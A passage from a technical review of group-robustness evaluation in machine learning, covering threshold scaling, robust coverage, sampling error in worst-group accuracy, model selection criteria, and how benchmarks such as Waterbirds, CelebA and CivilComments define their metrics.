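The network stays the same. With two classes, only the ratio of the constants matters, and changing it moves a threshold. In the example with two normal distributions, multiplying the rare class's probability by 19 moves the threshold from 2.47 to 1. Each choice of constants gives one pair of mean and worst-group accuracy, and a wide range of choices gives the curve. Seo and Han pick the constants that work best on a validation set with group labels, then apply them to the test set.

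On CelebA, using one constant per class raised an ERM network's worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 82.8%. Sorting the images into 20 clusters of similar features and choosing constants for each cluster gave 87.2%. Choosing separate constants for men and women gave 88.5%, but this needs a second model to predict the gender in each test photograph.

The same results include a mean of 95.8% for the scaled network, slightly higher than the 95.5% before scaling. It would be easy to conclude that the gain was free. But Seo and Han chose the constants separately for each measure, so the 95.8% belongs to a different setting from the 82.8%. Their more detailed results for one constant per class show what happens at each setting:

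| CelebA, ERM network | Worst group | Equal-weight mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 34.5% | 77.7% | 95.5% |
| Constants chosen for the worst group | 82.1% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Constants chosen for the mean | 45.0% | 81.7% | 95.8% |

Raising the worst group actually lowered the mean by 3.3 points, while the equal-weight mean rose by more than 13 points, as in the two-class example. The last row shows that the network's original threshold was slightly below the best even for the mean, and correcting it raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points without lowering the mean.

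Scaling had a much smaller effect on Waterbirds. One constant per class raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 76.3% to 81.6%, and the training-weighted mean stayed at 97.2%. The effect was probably smaller because the weakest groups on Waterbirds belong to different classes. In the *Just Train Twice* results, the two groups with the lowest accuracy on CelebA are blond men and blond women, so a higher score for "blond" helps both. On Waterbirds, they are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so a higher score for "waterbird" helps the first group and hurts the second. Constants that differ by background avoid this conflict, and they raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 89.3%.

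### Comparing methods by robust coverage

Seo and Han summarise each curve in a number they call robust coverage. For every required mean c between 0 and 1, they find the highest worst-group accuracy among the scalings whose mean is at least c. Robust coverage is the average of these values over all c:

robust coverage = ∫₀¹ max_s { WA_s : AA_s ≥ c } dc

Here WA_s is the worst-group accuracy with constants s, and AA_s is the mean accuracy with the same constants. The integral is approximated with 1,000 evenly spaced values of c. A second version of the measure replaces worst-group accuracy with the equal-weight mean.

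In the example with two normal distributions, robust coverage is about 79%. The best available worst-group accuracy is 84.1% for any required mean up to 84.1%, then falls to 31.8% as the required mean rises to 96.0%. No threshold achieves a higher mean than that, so required means above 96.0% contribute zero to robust coverage.

The table gives results for CelebA. Group reweighting makes each group count equally in the training loss, group subsampling discards examples until the groups are the same size, and class reweighting balances only the labels.

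| Method | Worst group, unscaled | Mean, unscaled | Worst group, scaled | Robust coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5% | 95.5% | 82.8% | 83.0% |
| Class reweighting | 70.6% | 94.2% | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| JTT | 75.1% | 89.8% | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Group subsampling | 87.8% | 91.9% | 88.3% | 83.6% |
| Group reweighting | 88.6% | 92.9% | 90.0% | 86.9% |
| Group DRO | 88.4% | 93.2% | 89.7% | 87.3% |

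Without scaling, JTT's worst-group accuracy is 40 points higher than ERM's, but its robust coverage is almost 6 points lower. Class reweighting has nearly the same coverage as ERM, and Seo and Han conclude that it only selects another point on ERM's curve. Group DRO does have a better curve than ERM, but scaling reduces its lead on the worst group from 54 points to 7.

Seo and Han write that a scaled ERM network matches or even outperforms recent methods. On CelebA, with one scaling constant per class, the scaled ERM network matches or outperforms JTT but not group DRO. Even without scaling, group DRO has higher worst-group accuracy and higher mean accuracy than the scaled ERM network.

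The comparison also shows that part of the drop in the mean comes from discarding data. On Waterbirds, group subsampling discards about 95% of the training photographs. Its worst-group accuracy is almost the same as that of group reweighting (86.5% and 86.1%), but its mean is much lower (87.3% and 95.1%). On FMoW, a set of satellite images from different regions and years, group DRO was slightly worse than ERM on worst-group accuracy, mean accuracy and robust coverage.

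Robust coverage counts every required mean equally, including requirements as low as 30% that no one would accept, so it mostly reflects the curve's maximum. In the two-class example, 71 of the 79 points come from requirements too low to have any effect. Robust coverage is also optimistic. ERM's coverage on CelebA is higher than the worst-group accuracy ERM reached with constants chosen on validation data, so the measure evidently uses the best constants for the data being measured, which a user could not know in advance.

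### Whether the gains come from features or from the final decision

Seo and Han point out that scaling adds nothing to what a network has learned about its inputs, and they suspect that many training methods also mostly adjust predictions. Yang and colleagues tested a related idea by splitting networks into a feature extractor and a final classifier and balancing the training of each part separately. On datasets dominated by spurious correlations, balancing the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points over ERM, while balancing the feature extractor lowered it by 0.3. Where the main problem was class imbalance, balancing the classifier raised it by 11.9 points and balancing the feature extractor lowered it by 0.2.

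Where some attribute values were simply rare, however, balancing the classifier had no effect and balancing the features gained 1.1 points. Retraining a classifier is also more powerful than scaling its scores, because it can reduce the weight on background features. So these results suggest that few methods learn much better features, but they do not show that most methods only move a threshold.

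### The correlation with the equal-weight mean

The positive correlation that Yang and colleagues found between worst-group accuracy and the equal-weight mean was roughly linear, and it might seem to show that the two goals do not conflict. But part of the correlation is built in, because the worst group is one of the groups being averaged. For m groups,

equal-weight mean = (1/m) × worst-group accuracy + (1 − 1/m) × average of the other groups

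With four equally weighted groups, each point of worst-group accuracy contributes a quarter of a point to the mean. Suppose that, across a collection of models, worst-group accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of the other three groups has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are unrelated. The worst group then contributes a standard deviation of 2.5 points to the mean, and the other groups contribute 1.5. The correlation between worst-group accuracy and the mean is 2.5/√(2.5² + 1.5²), or 0.86, even though worst-group accuracy doesn't predict accuracy on the other groups.

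Worst-group accuracy and mean accuracy can be positively correlated even when every other group loses accuracy as the worst group improves. If the worst of four groups gains 10 points and the other three lose 3 points each, the equal-weight mean still rises by a quarter of a point. With the same changes, if the worst group is waterbirds on land, the training-weighted mean falls by about 2.8 points. A plot of worst-group accuracy against the average accuracy of the other groups would be more informative.

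Izmailov and colleagues found that pretrained networks with higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also tended to have higher mean accuracy. This is better evidence that the two can improve together, because the worst group has so little weight in the training-weighted mean that almost none of the correlation can come from its being counted there. But the networks differed in the quality of their features, so raising worst-group accuracy could still lower the mean within each network.

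Pan and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy correlates positively with the equal-weight mean when they studied how to divide a training set among groups. They conclude that maximising this mean can improve the worst group "without an explicit tradeoff". The objection about the built-in part applies to their plot too, but they also ran a more direct test. Starting from one skewed version of Waterbirds, they used their model to calculate which groups to add photographs to, first to raise the equal-weight mean and then, separately, to raise worst-group accuracy. After 15 rounds of additions, worst-group accuracy was 83.9% with the first aim and 84.3% with the second, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The test doesn't show how either aim affects the training-weighted mean, because they evaluated every model on balanced data.

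## Sampling error in the minimum, and choosing models by it

Many comparisons between training methods depend on differences of one or two points in worst-group accuracy. Test sets often have too few examples from the worst group to measure such differences reliably, because that group is usually one of the smallest. Choosing a model by worst-group validation accuracy has the same problem, since the rare groups in validation sets are usually no larger.

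### How precise a single group accuracy is

A group's test examples are a sample of the examples the group could have contained. If the classifier's true accuracy on the group is a and the n examples are independent, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(a(1 − a)/n)

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. For an accuracy of 90% on the 642 images of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set, that is ±2.3 points. If the test set had the same group proportions as the training set, it would contain only about 64 of these images, and the interval would be about ±7 points.

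| Test group | Examples | 95% interval at 90% accuracy | Effect of one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 642 | ±2.3 points | 0.16 points |
| CivilComments: smallest group | about 510 | ±2.6 points | 0.20 points |
| CelebA: blond men | 180 | ±4.4 points | 0.56 points |
| Reduced CelebA: every group | 100 | ±5.9 points | 1.00 point |

The CelebA test set is more than three times as large as the Waterbirds test set, but its smallest group is less than a third the size of the smallest Waterbirds group. *ExMap* lists 180 blond men among CelebA's 19,962 test photographs. The next smallest group, blond women, has 2,480. The reduced CelebA that *HSFM* uses has 100 test photographs from each group.

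The CivilComments figure is an estimate. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, count 1,685 comments in the smallest group of the full dataset, and Yang and colleagues count 1,003 in the smallest group of the training set. If both counts refer to the same group, 682 comments remain for validation and testing. About 510 of them are in the test set if the group makes up the same fraction of the validation and test sets.

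Intervals are wider for accuracies closer to 50%. The original ERM results of 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA have intervals of about ±3.8 and ±7.2 points.

The simple formula breaks down for very small groups and for accuracies near 100%. One version of Waterbirds has only 13 waterbirds on land in its validation set. If a model gets 12 of them right, the formula gives an interval from 78% to 107%. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true accuracies are compatible with the observed count. For a measured accuracy â and z = 1.96, its ends are

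[â + z²/2n ± z√(â(1 − â)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 out of 13, the interval runs from 67% to 99%. Recent tools for evaluating models by group use this interval, including *meval* (2025) and the method in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026).

### Test-set error and the spread over training runs

The figure after the ± sign in most results tables shows how much the results vary when researchers train the same model several times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. It doesn't include sampling error in the test set, because every run uses the same test photographs. If the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set happen to be easier to classify than blond men in general, all the runs will score too high on that group, and averaging more runs will not correct the error.

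Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues ran each setting five times in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022). The last column below is the standard error from the test set, assuming the worst group is blond men on CelebA and one of the two waterbird groups on Waterbirds.

| | Worst-group accuracy | Standard deviation over runs | Test-set standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
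| Group DRO, CelebA | 86.9% | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Group DRO, Waterbirds | 87.1% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| JTT, CelebA | 75.6% | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| JTT, Waterbirds | 85.6% | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Either error can be the larger one. The 95% interval for JTT's Waterbirds result on new photographs is about ±2.7 points, although the result looks precise to a fraction of a point.

The most extreme case in the other direction is Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset for detecting tumours in small patches of tissue scans. The test set has 85,054 patches from a hospital absent from training. At the 70.3% accuracy that Koh and colleagues report for ERM, the formula gives a standard error of 0.16 points, which is too low because the patches come from only ten slides and are not independent. The standard deviation over ten seeds was 6.4 points, so Koh and colleagues ask for ten seeds on this dataset instead of the usual three.

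A reader also has to check what the ± sign stands for. Koh and colleagues report standard deviations, which describe the spread among single runs. The standard error of their ten-run average is about 2.0 points, smaller than the standard deviation by a factor of √10. Mussard and colleagues report standard errors, so their ± values look smaller for the same amount of variation.

Two models tested on the same photographs share much of their sampling error, so the difference between them is more precise than a reader would infer from their separate intervals. If one model is right and the other wrong on 12 of the 180 blond men, and the reverse is true for 5, the difference is 3.9 points with a standard error of 2.3. Two separate samples of 180 would give a standard error of nearly 4. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), which evaluates clinical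 prediction models, takes advantage of this by calculating each difference from ERM on the same resampled patients.

### Why the measured minimum tends to be too low

Each measured group accuracy is right on average, but the lowest of them is not. When several groups have similar true accuracies, the lowest measured accuracy usually belongs to a group whose test sample was unusually hard. An unusually easy sample in one group does not make up for this, because another group then has the lowest accuracy. If â_g is the measured accuracy of group g and E stands for the average over possible test sets,

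E[min_g â_g] ≤ min_g E[â_g] = min_g a_g

If a model has a true accuracy of 90% on every group and each group has 642 test images, each measured group accuracy has a standard error of 1.18 points. The expected minimum is then 88.8% with four groups and 87.9% with 16. In the Waterbirds test set, where the two landbird groups are larger, it would be about 89.0%. With 180 images in every group, it would be 87.7% for four groups and 86.1% for 16.

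The bias nearly vanishes when one group is clearly the worst. For two groups of 642 images that both have a true accuracy of 90%, the measured minimum is too low by 0.7 points on average. If the second group's true accuracy is 92% instead, the bias is less than 0.1 points.

ERM often leaves one group far below the rest, so its measured minimum is close to unbiased. Group DRO tends to bring the groups closer together, which makes its measured minimum slightly too low. Comparing these minimums therefore slightly understates the gain from robust training, by at most about a point on Waterbirds.

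### The formula in *Stylized Meta-Album*

The number of groups matters most in *Stylized Meta-Album*, which Mussard and colleagues built for experiments with many groups. They redrew 12 image datasets of 20 classes each in 20 visual styles, such as Chinese art or autumn leaves, so each dataset has 400 groups. An experiment with K classes and K styles uses K² of them.

In an appendix, they give the expected minimum as

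μ − σ√(2 log K²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group accuracies. They present this as an equality for any independent accuracies with the same mean and standard deviation. It is really an approximation for a very large number of normally distributed values, and it overstates the drop when there are few groups. The table compares it with the exact result for normal distributions, using 642 images per group and a true accuracy of 90%.

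| Groups | Exact drop, in standard errors | Drop by the formula | Exact expected minimum | Expected minimum by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 87.9% | 87.2% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.88 | 87.2% | 86.6% |
| 400 | 2.97 | 3.46 | 86.5% | 85.9% |

For four groups, the formula overstates the drop by more than 60%. Mussard and colleagues use it only to argue that the expected minimum falls as the number of groups grows, which is true even without the formula.

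Part of that fall is real, because their σ covers true differences between groups as well as sampling error, and a larger collection of groups is more likely to include a truly difficult one. More test images would remove only the part that comes from sampling error.

### Intervals for the worst group

Sampling error also exaggerates the gaps between groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and calculated six summaries of the differences between groups, including the highest accuracy minus the lowest. All six were too large on average, even when the model was equally accurate on every group.

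They correct one of the six, the variance between groups. On average, the variance of the measured accuracies equals the variance of the true accuracies plus the mean squared standard error, so they subtract an estimate of the mean squared standard error. Suppose four groups have measured accuracies of 88%, 90%, 91% and 93%, which have a variance of 4.3 squared points. With 180 examples in each group, the mean squared standard error is 4.8, so sampling error could explain all the variation. With 642 examples in each group, it is 1.3, and the corrected standard deviation between groups is about 1.7 points.

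This does not correct the minimum, which has no equally simple correction because its bias depends on how close the unknown true accuracies are to each other.

The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval for a complicated statistic. It draws many new samples from the test set with replacement and recalculates the statistic on each. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* applies it to worst-group performance, using 1,000 samples. It finds the worst group separately in each sample and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It also pools the results of five trained models, so the interval covers variation between models as well as sampling error.

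But resampling adds more noise, and taking the minimum again adds more bias. In the example with four equal groups of 642 images, the true minimum is 90%, the measured minimum averages 88.8%, and the resampled minimum averages about 88.3%. Lum and colleagues found the same problem with the variance. When 100 groups had equal true accuracy, 95% bootstrap intervals for their corrected variance never contained the true value. After they also corrected for the noise from resampling, the intervals contained it more than 99% of the time.

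Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, start from an interval for each group instead. They propose two measures:

lower = min_g (â_g − 1.64 × SE_g)

upper = min_g (â_g + 1.64 × SE_g)

where SE_g is the standard error for group g. The lower one is for a pessimist, who assumes that a model fails some group until the data show otherwise. The upper one is for an optimist, who assumes the reverse. If a CelebA model scores 87% on blond men, 90% on blond women and higher on everyone else, the measures are 82.9% and 91.0%. Here the upper figure comes from blond women, whose accuracy the test set measures much more precisely.

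Himmelreich and colleagues set aside the problem of testing many groups at once when they introduce these measures. The lower measure needs no adjustment as a bound on the true minimum. It can be too high only if the lower limit for the truly worst group is too high, which happens about 5% of the time regardless of the number of groups. The upper measure needs an adjustment because an error in any group can make it too low. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of groups, raises it from 91.0% to 91.4% in the example. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to get bounds that hold for all groups in a collection at once, even if the collection is infinite. An auditor can use these bounds to flag groups on which a model does badly or certify groups on which it does well enough.

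The choice between the two measures also affects incentives. Someone who reports the upper one can benefit from few examples of a badly served group, because a wide interval makes it hard to show that the group's accuracy is low. With the lower one, more data usually help. When Himmelreich and colleagues simulated extra data collection on standard fairness datasets, both measures tended to rise, so the bad incentive did not appear there. But those experiments added training data, which can improve the model itself, so they are weaker evidence about someone who only has to decide how many people to test.

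### Larger groups, pooled groups and softer minimums

More test examples from the rare groups reduce both the sampling error and the bias. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it for CelebA's blond men would take 720 photographs instead of 180. Equal group sizes do not help by themselves. The reduced CelebA in *HSFM* is balanced, but a model with 90% true accuracy on all four groups would still have an expected measured minimum of 86.9%.

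Where real examples are scarce, *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) proposes generating synthetic ones. In its experiments on small subgroups, synthetic test data reduced the largest errors in estimated accuracy, compared with using the real test data alone. This result depends on the generator representing the small group accurately, which is hardest to check when the group has few real examples.

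Another option is to merge small groups. Idrissi and colleagues trained group DRO on a version of CivilComments that replaces eight identity attributes with one, which records whether a comment mentions any of those identities. The smallest training group then has 12,731 comments instead of about 1,000. Merging test groups in the same way would give narrower intervals, but the average for all identities could hide a low accuracy on comments about one religion.

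Statistical models can share information between groups without merging them. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates each group's performance partly from groups with some of the same attributes. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing the standard intervals by 20% would take about 56% more examples. Some of the new intervals were still so wide that the paper calls the data inconclusive and warns against treating such intervals as evidence of equal performance.

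These problems grow quickly when groups combine several attributes. Himmelreich and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2,592 groups. *meval* lets users ignore groups below a chosen size, which is practical, but Lum and colleagues point out that such rules can exclude people who are already marginalised.

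A researcher can also replace the minimum with a less sensitive summary. Mussard and colleagues average the accuracies of the M lowest groups. For 16 groups with 642 images each and a true accuracy of 90%, the expected average of the lowest three is 88.4%, while the expected minimum is 87.9%. The average of the M lowest is also the lowest mean accuracy over all mixtures in which no group has a share above 1/M. With M = 3, mean accuracy is therefore at least this average in any population where no group exceeds a third.

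A power mean uses all the groups but gives the low ones more influence:

(Σ_g a_g^p / m)^(1/p)

With p = 1 the power mean is the equal-weight mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Google's Jigsaw unit used p = −5 in its 2019 Kaggle competition on toxic comments, where it applied the power mean to the AUC scores of identity groups. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The comments came from the defunct platform Civil Comments. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), the platform released 1.8 million comments, of which 450,000 have labels for the identities they mention.

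This power mean, when applied to accuracies, separates two models that have the same minimum. Group accuracies of 70%, 72%, 75% and 75% have a power mean of 72.8%, while 70%, 95%, 96% and 99% have one of 84.1%. In the second model, a one-point fall in the lowest accuracy lowers the power mean by about three quarters of a point, compared with a quarter of a point for the equal-weight mean. The drawback is that 84.1% is not the accuracy on any group or mixture that a user could name in advance.

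### Choosing a model by its mean accuracy

Researchers use the validation set to choose when to stop training and to choose hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not adjust. The criterion they use for these choices can matter more than the training method.

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations for each of seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They chose the best combination and stopping point once by worst-group accuracy on the validation set and once by mean accuracy. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

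| Method | Test worst-group accuracy, chosen by worst group | Loss when chosen by mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 15.6 |
| JTT | 74.1% | 19.7 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 14.9 |

The average loss is about 16.5 points. Yang and colleagues cite this work for a drop of over 20%, but only class subsampling lost that much. The average loss is still more than twice the 7 points that separate group DRO from ERM. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more in the validation set than in training.

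Mean accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing models because rare groups have so little weight in it. On CelebA's validation set, a 10-point rise in accuracy on the 182 blond men raises the fraction of all images classified correctly by 0.09 points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.15 points for a mean of 95%. A model that does much better on blond men can easily have a lower mean than one that does slightly better on everyone else.

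Choosing by worst-group accuracy has the opposite problem, because it depends on very few examples. Two models might have true accuracies of 90% and 80% on waterbirds on land, with unrelated errors. On the 133 such photographs in the original Waterbirds validation set, the worse model would match or beat the better one only about 1% of the time. On the 13 in the skewed version, it would do so about a third of the time.

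The winning validation score is also too high on average, because it is the best of many noisy results. If 50 candidates all had a true accuracy of 85% on blond men and their errors were independent, the best would score about 91% on the 182 photographs of blond men in CelebA's validation set. The effect is smaller in practice because candidates are scored on the same photographs and make many of the same mistakes, but it is still a reason to report accuracy on a separate test set.

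### Choosing without attribute labels

Computing worst-group accuracy on the validation set requires attribute labels, which are often missing. Yang and colleagues therefore compared criteria that need only the class labels. For each trained model, they used each criterion to pick a stopping point and compared the worst-group test accuracy there with the accuracy at the best possible stopping point. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy were lost, and the average is over six datasets. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays, and MetaShift consists of photographs of cats and dogs.

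| Criterion on the validation set | Average | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

Choosing the stopping point by the lowest class accuracy lost 1.8 points on average relative to the best possible stopping point, compared with 15.0 when choosing by overall accuracy. Some of the 1.8 points is probably noise, because the best possible stopping point is the highest of many measured test results. Luck contributes to that result, so no criterion could match it every time.

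How well this criterion works seems to depend on class imbalance. Yang and colleagues classify four of the six datasets as class-imbalanced, and on those four, selecting models by lowest class accuracy instead of overall accuracy reduces the average loss from 20.8 points to 2.2. The two criteria do almost equally well on MetaShift, which has a spurious correlation but no marked class imbalance.

Class accuracy can completely fail to reveal a shortcut. On a validation set with the Waterbirds training mix, a rule that uses only the background would score 95% on each class. CelebA is more favourable to class accuracy because its two weakest groups belong to the same class.

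### Choosing by the lowest three groups

With many groups, the minimum can be a poor criterion even when all the labels are available. Mussard and colleagues observed worst-group accuracies close to zero on their harder datasets. If most settings score zero, an automatic hyperparameter search has almost nothing to guide it.

They tested the average accuracy of the lowest three groups as an alternative to the minimum. In each experiment, every class appears mostly in one style in the training set, while the validation and test sets are balanced. They trained models with group subsampling and chose the hyperparameters by overall accuracy, by worst-group accuracy or by the average of the lowest three. The table gives the worst-group test accuracies for eight classes and eight styles, or 64 groups. Each figure is the average of 50 runs, with five seeds for each of ten selections of classes and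 styles.

| Dataset | Chosen by overall accuracy | Chosen by the minimum | Chosen by the lowest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants (Plt-Net) | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial images (Resisc) | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Choosing models by the lowest three groups did better than choosing by the minimum on five of the six datasets, by 4 points on average over all six. Most of that gain comes from Birds and Plants, the only datasets where the difference is clearly larger than its standard error. With 16 groups, the lowest three did better on three datasets and worse on three. Mussard and colleagues recommend the criterion when there are many groups, but these results support that only moderately.

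Choosing models by overall accuracy also worked better than choosing them by the minimum on four of the six datasets, although it worked very poorly in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues. This is probably because the validation sets were balanced. With 64 groups of similar size, overall accuracy is close to the equal-weight mean, so no large group dominates it, and it has much less sampling error than the minimum.

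All these criteria assume that the validation groups resemble the test groups. In Camelyon17, the validation patches come from one new hospital and the test patches from another. The standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across seeds was 3.1 points at the validation hospital and 6.4 at the test hospital. Some models did well at both hospitals, but Koh and colleagues found that the training and validation data were not enough to identify them reliably.

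## What the main benchmarks report

The definition of "average accuracy" varies by benchmark, and "worst-group accuracy" can be the lowest of four group accuracies or of several hundred. The table gives the usual convention for each main benchmark. SubpopBench is the collection of 12 datasets that Yang and colleagues used to compare training methods.

| Benchmark | Groups | Robust metric | Usual mean |
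|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4: bird by background | Lowest group accuracy | Training-weighted |
| CelebA | 4: hair colour by gender | Lowest group accuracy | Training-weighted or plain fraction correct (nearly equal) |
| MultiNLI | 6: relation by negation | Lowest group accuracy | Training-weighted or plain fraction correct (nearly equal) |
| CivilComments | 16, overlapping: 8 identities by toxic or not | Lowest group accuracy | Plain fraction of all comments correct |
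| FMoW | 5 world regions | Lowest region accuracy | Plain fraction of all images correct |
| UrbanCars | 8: car by background by object | Lowest group accuracy | Training-weighted |
| SubpopBench | Usually label by attribute | Lowest group accuracy | Plain fraction correct, and an equal-weight mean |

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Most papers that use Waterbirds compute mean accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set. Yang and colleagues instead define average accuracy as accuracy over all samples, which on Waterbirds weights each group by its share of the test set.

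The two weighting rules give nearly the same mean on CelebA and MultiNLI, unless a researcher changes the test set. *HSFM* uses a reduced CelebA with balanced groups, so the plain fraction correct weights every group equally, and blond men count for a quarter of the mean instead of under 1%.

### The sixteen groups of CivilComments

In CivilComments, models classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. In the WILDS version, Koh and colleagues record which, if any, of eight identities each comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. These labels describe the comment's text, not its writer. Each identity defines two groups, one of toxic comments that mention it and one of non-toxic comments that mention it, for 16 groups in all.

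These groups overlap, and many comments belong to none of them. For example, the data includes a non-toxic comment in two groups, which asks what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing, and a toxic comment in no group, which tells someone to learn to write a coherent sentence.

The table shows the size of each test group and the accuracy of a WILDS baseline, a group DRO model that balances the losses on toxic and non-toxic comments. The last column pools each identity's two groups, weighted by size.

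| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Accuracy | Toxic comments | Accuracy | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 12,092 | 88.4% | 2,203 | 75.1% | 86.4% |
| Female | 14,179 | 90.0% | 2,270 | 73.7% | 87.8% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 76.0% | 1,216 | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 92.6% | 1,260 | 69.2% | 90.4% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 80.7% | 1,627 | 72.1% | 78.7% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 87.4% | 520 | 72.0% | 85.1% |
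| Black | 3,335 | 72.2% | 1,537 | 79.6% | 74.5% |
| White | 5,723 | 73.4% | 2,246 | 78.8% | 74.9% |

The 16 group sizes add up to 71,854, while the test set has 133,782 comments. That sum counts some comments more than once, so at least 61,928 comments, or 46% of the test set, mention none of the eight identities.

The mean in WILDS is the fraction of all 133,782 comments that the model classifies correctly, which is 90.2%. It differs from the average of the 16 group accuracies, which is 83.9% when weighted by group size and 78.4% when weighted equally. The published mean is higher, presumably because comments that mention no identity are easier to classify.

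The guarantee that comes with worst-group accuracy does not extend to the comments outside the 16 groups.

SubpopBench seems to use yet another set of comments. Yang and colleagues list 71,854 test comments for CivilComments, which is exactly the sum of the 16 group sizes. So they appear to count a comment once for each identity it mentions and drop comments that mention none. If so, their average accuracy for the model above would be about 83.9%, more than 6 points below the WILDS figure for the same predictions.

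### Eight groups instead of sixteen

The number of groups also changes the lowest group accuracy. Grouping the comments by identity alone would give eight groups, and the lowest accuracy in the table would be 74.5%, for comments that mention Black people. Splitting each identity into toxic and non-toxic comments gives 16 groups, and the lowest accuracy is 69.2%, for toxic comments that mention Christians. Pooling toxic and non-toxic comments hides this result, because comments that mention Christians have the highest pooled accuracy of the eight identities.

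Koh and colleagues split the comments about each identity by label because a model could have equal pooled accuracy on two identities while flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. They would still regard such a model as biased.

The difference between worst-group accuracy over eight groups and over 16 is probably larger for ERM, which does worse on toxic comments. ERM classified 57.4% of the toxic comments about other religions correctly. If it got 95% of the non-toxic ones right, its pooled accuracy for that identity would be 89.4%. Worst-group scores over eight groups are therefore not comparable with scores over 16, or with scores from the four-group version that Idrissi and colleagues made by merging all the identities.

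Several other decisions affect the WILDS score. Koh and colleagues merged rare identities into "LGBTQ" and "other religions" so that every test group would have at least 500 comments, and they tripled the size of the test set. They left out mentions of mental illness for lack of data. They also dropped the AUC-based score of the original Kaggle competition, partly because AUC for each identity assumes that a classifier could use a different threshold for each one. They acknowledge that their replacement treats a missed toxic comment and a false alarm as equally bad, and that it can't measure how a model does on comments that mention two identities, because there are too few of those.

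### CivilComments results, old and recent

The WILDS baselines used DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. The 2026 results come from *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues), which also reports the lowest accuracy among 16 groups.

| | Text model | Mean | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Koh and colleagues | DistilBERT | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Class reweighting, Koh and colleagues | DistilBERT | 89.8% | 69.2% |
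| Group DRO, Koh and colleagues | DistilBERT | 89.9% | 70.0% |
| ERM, Chen and colleagues | Linear | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Group DRO, Chen and colleagues | Linear | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| LV-Group, Chen and colleagues | Linear | 82.8% | 51.6% |

In the older results, nearly all of the gain over ERM comes from weighting the two classes equally. Class reweighting raises worst-group accuracy by 13 points without using any identity labels. Group DRO adds less than a point more, which is well within the spread between runs.

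Koh and colleagues trained the group DRO model in that row on four groups rather than the 16 that the benchmark measures, because its algorithm requires groups that do not overlap. They formed the four by combining the label with whether a comment mentions Black people. They picked that identity because an earlier model had done worst on it among non-toxic comments. The group DRO model did slightly better than the earlier one on those groups but worse on some others, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. Koh and colleagues also tried 512 groups, one for every combination of label and identities, and got similar results.

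The 2026 scores are much lower because Chen and colleagues deliberately used a simple model, a linear classifier on counts of short word sequences. They wanted to compare training objectives rather than compete with fine-tuned language models. The gap between mean and worst-group accuracy is extreme for their ERM classifier, which labels 89.1% of all comments correctly but only 2.2% of those in its worst group, presumably a group of toxic comments that it almost always labels harmless.

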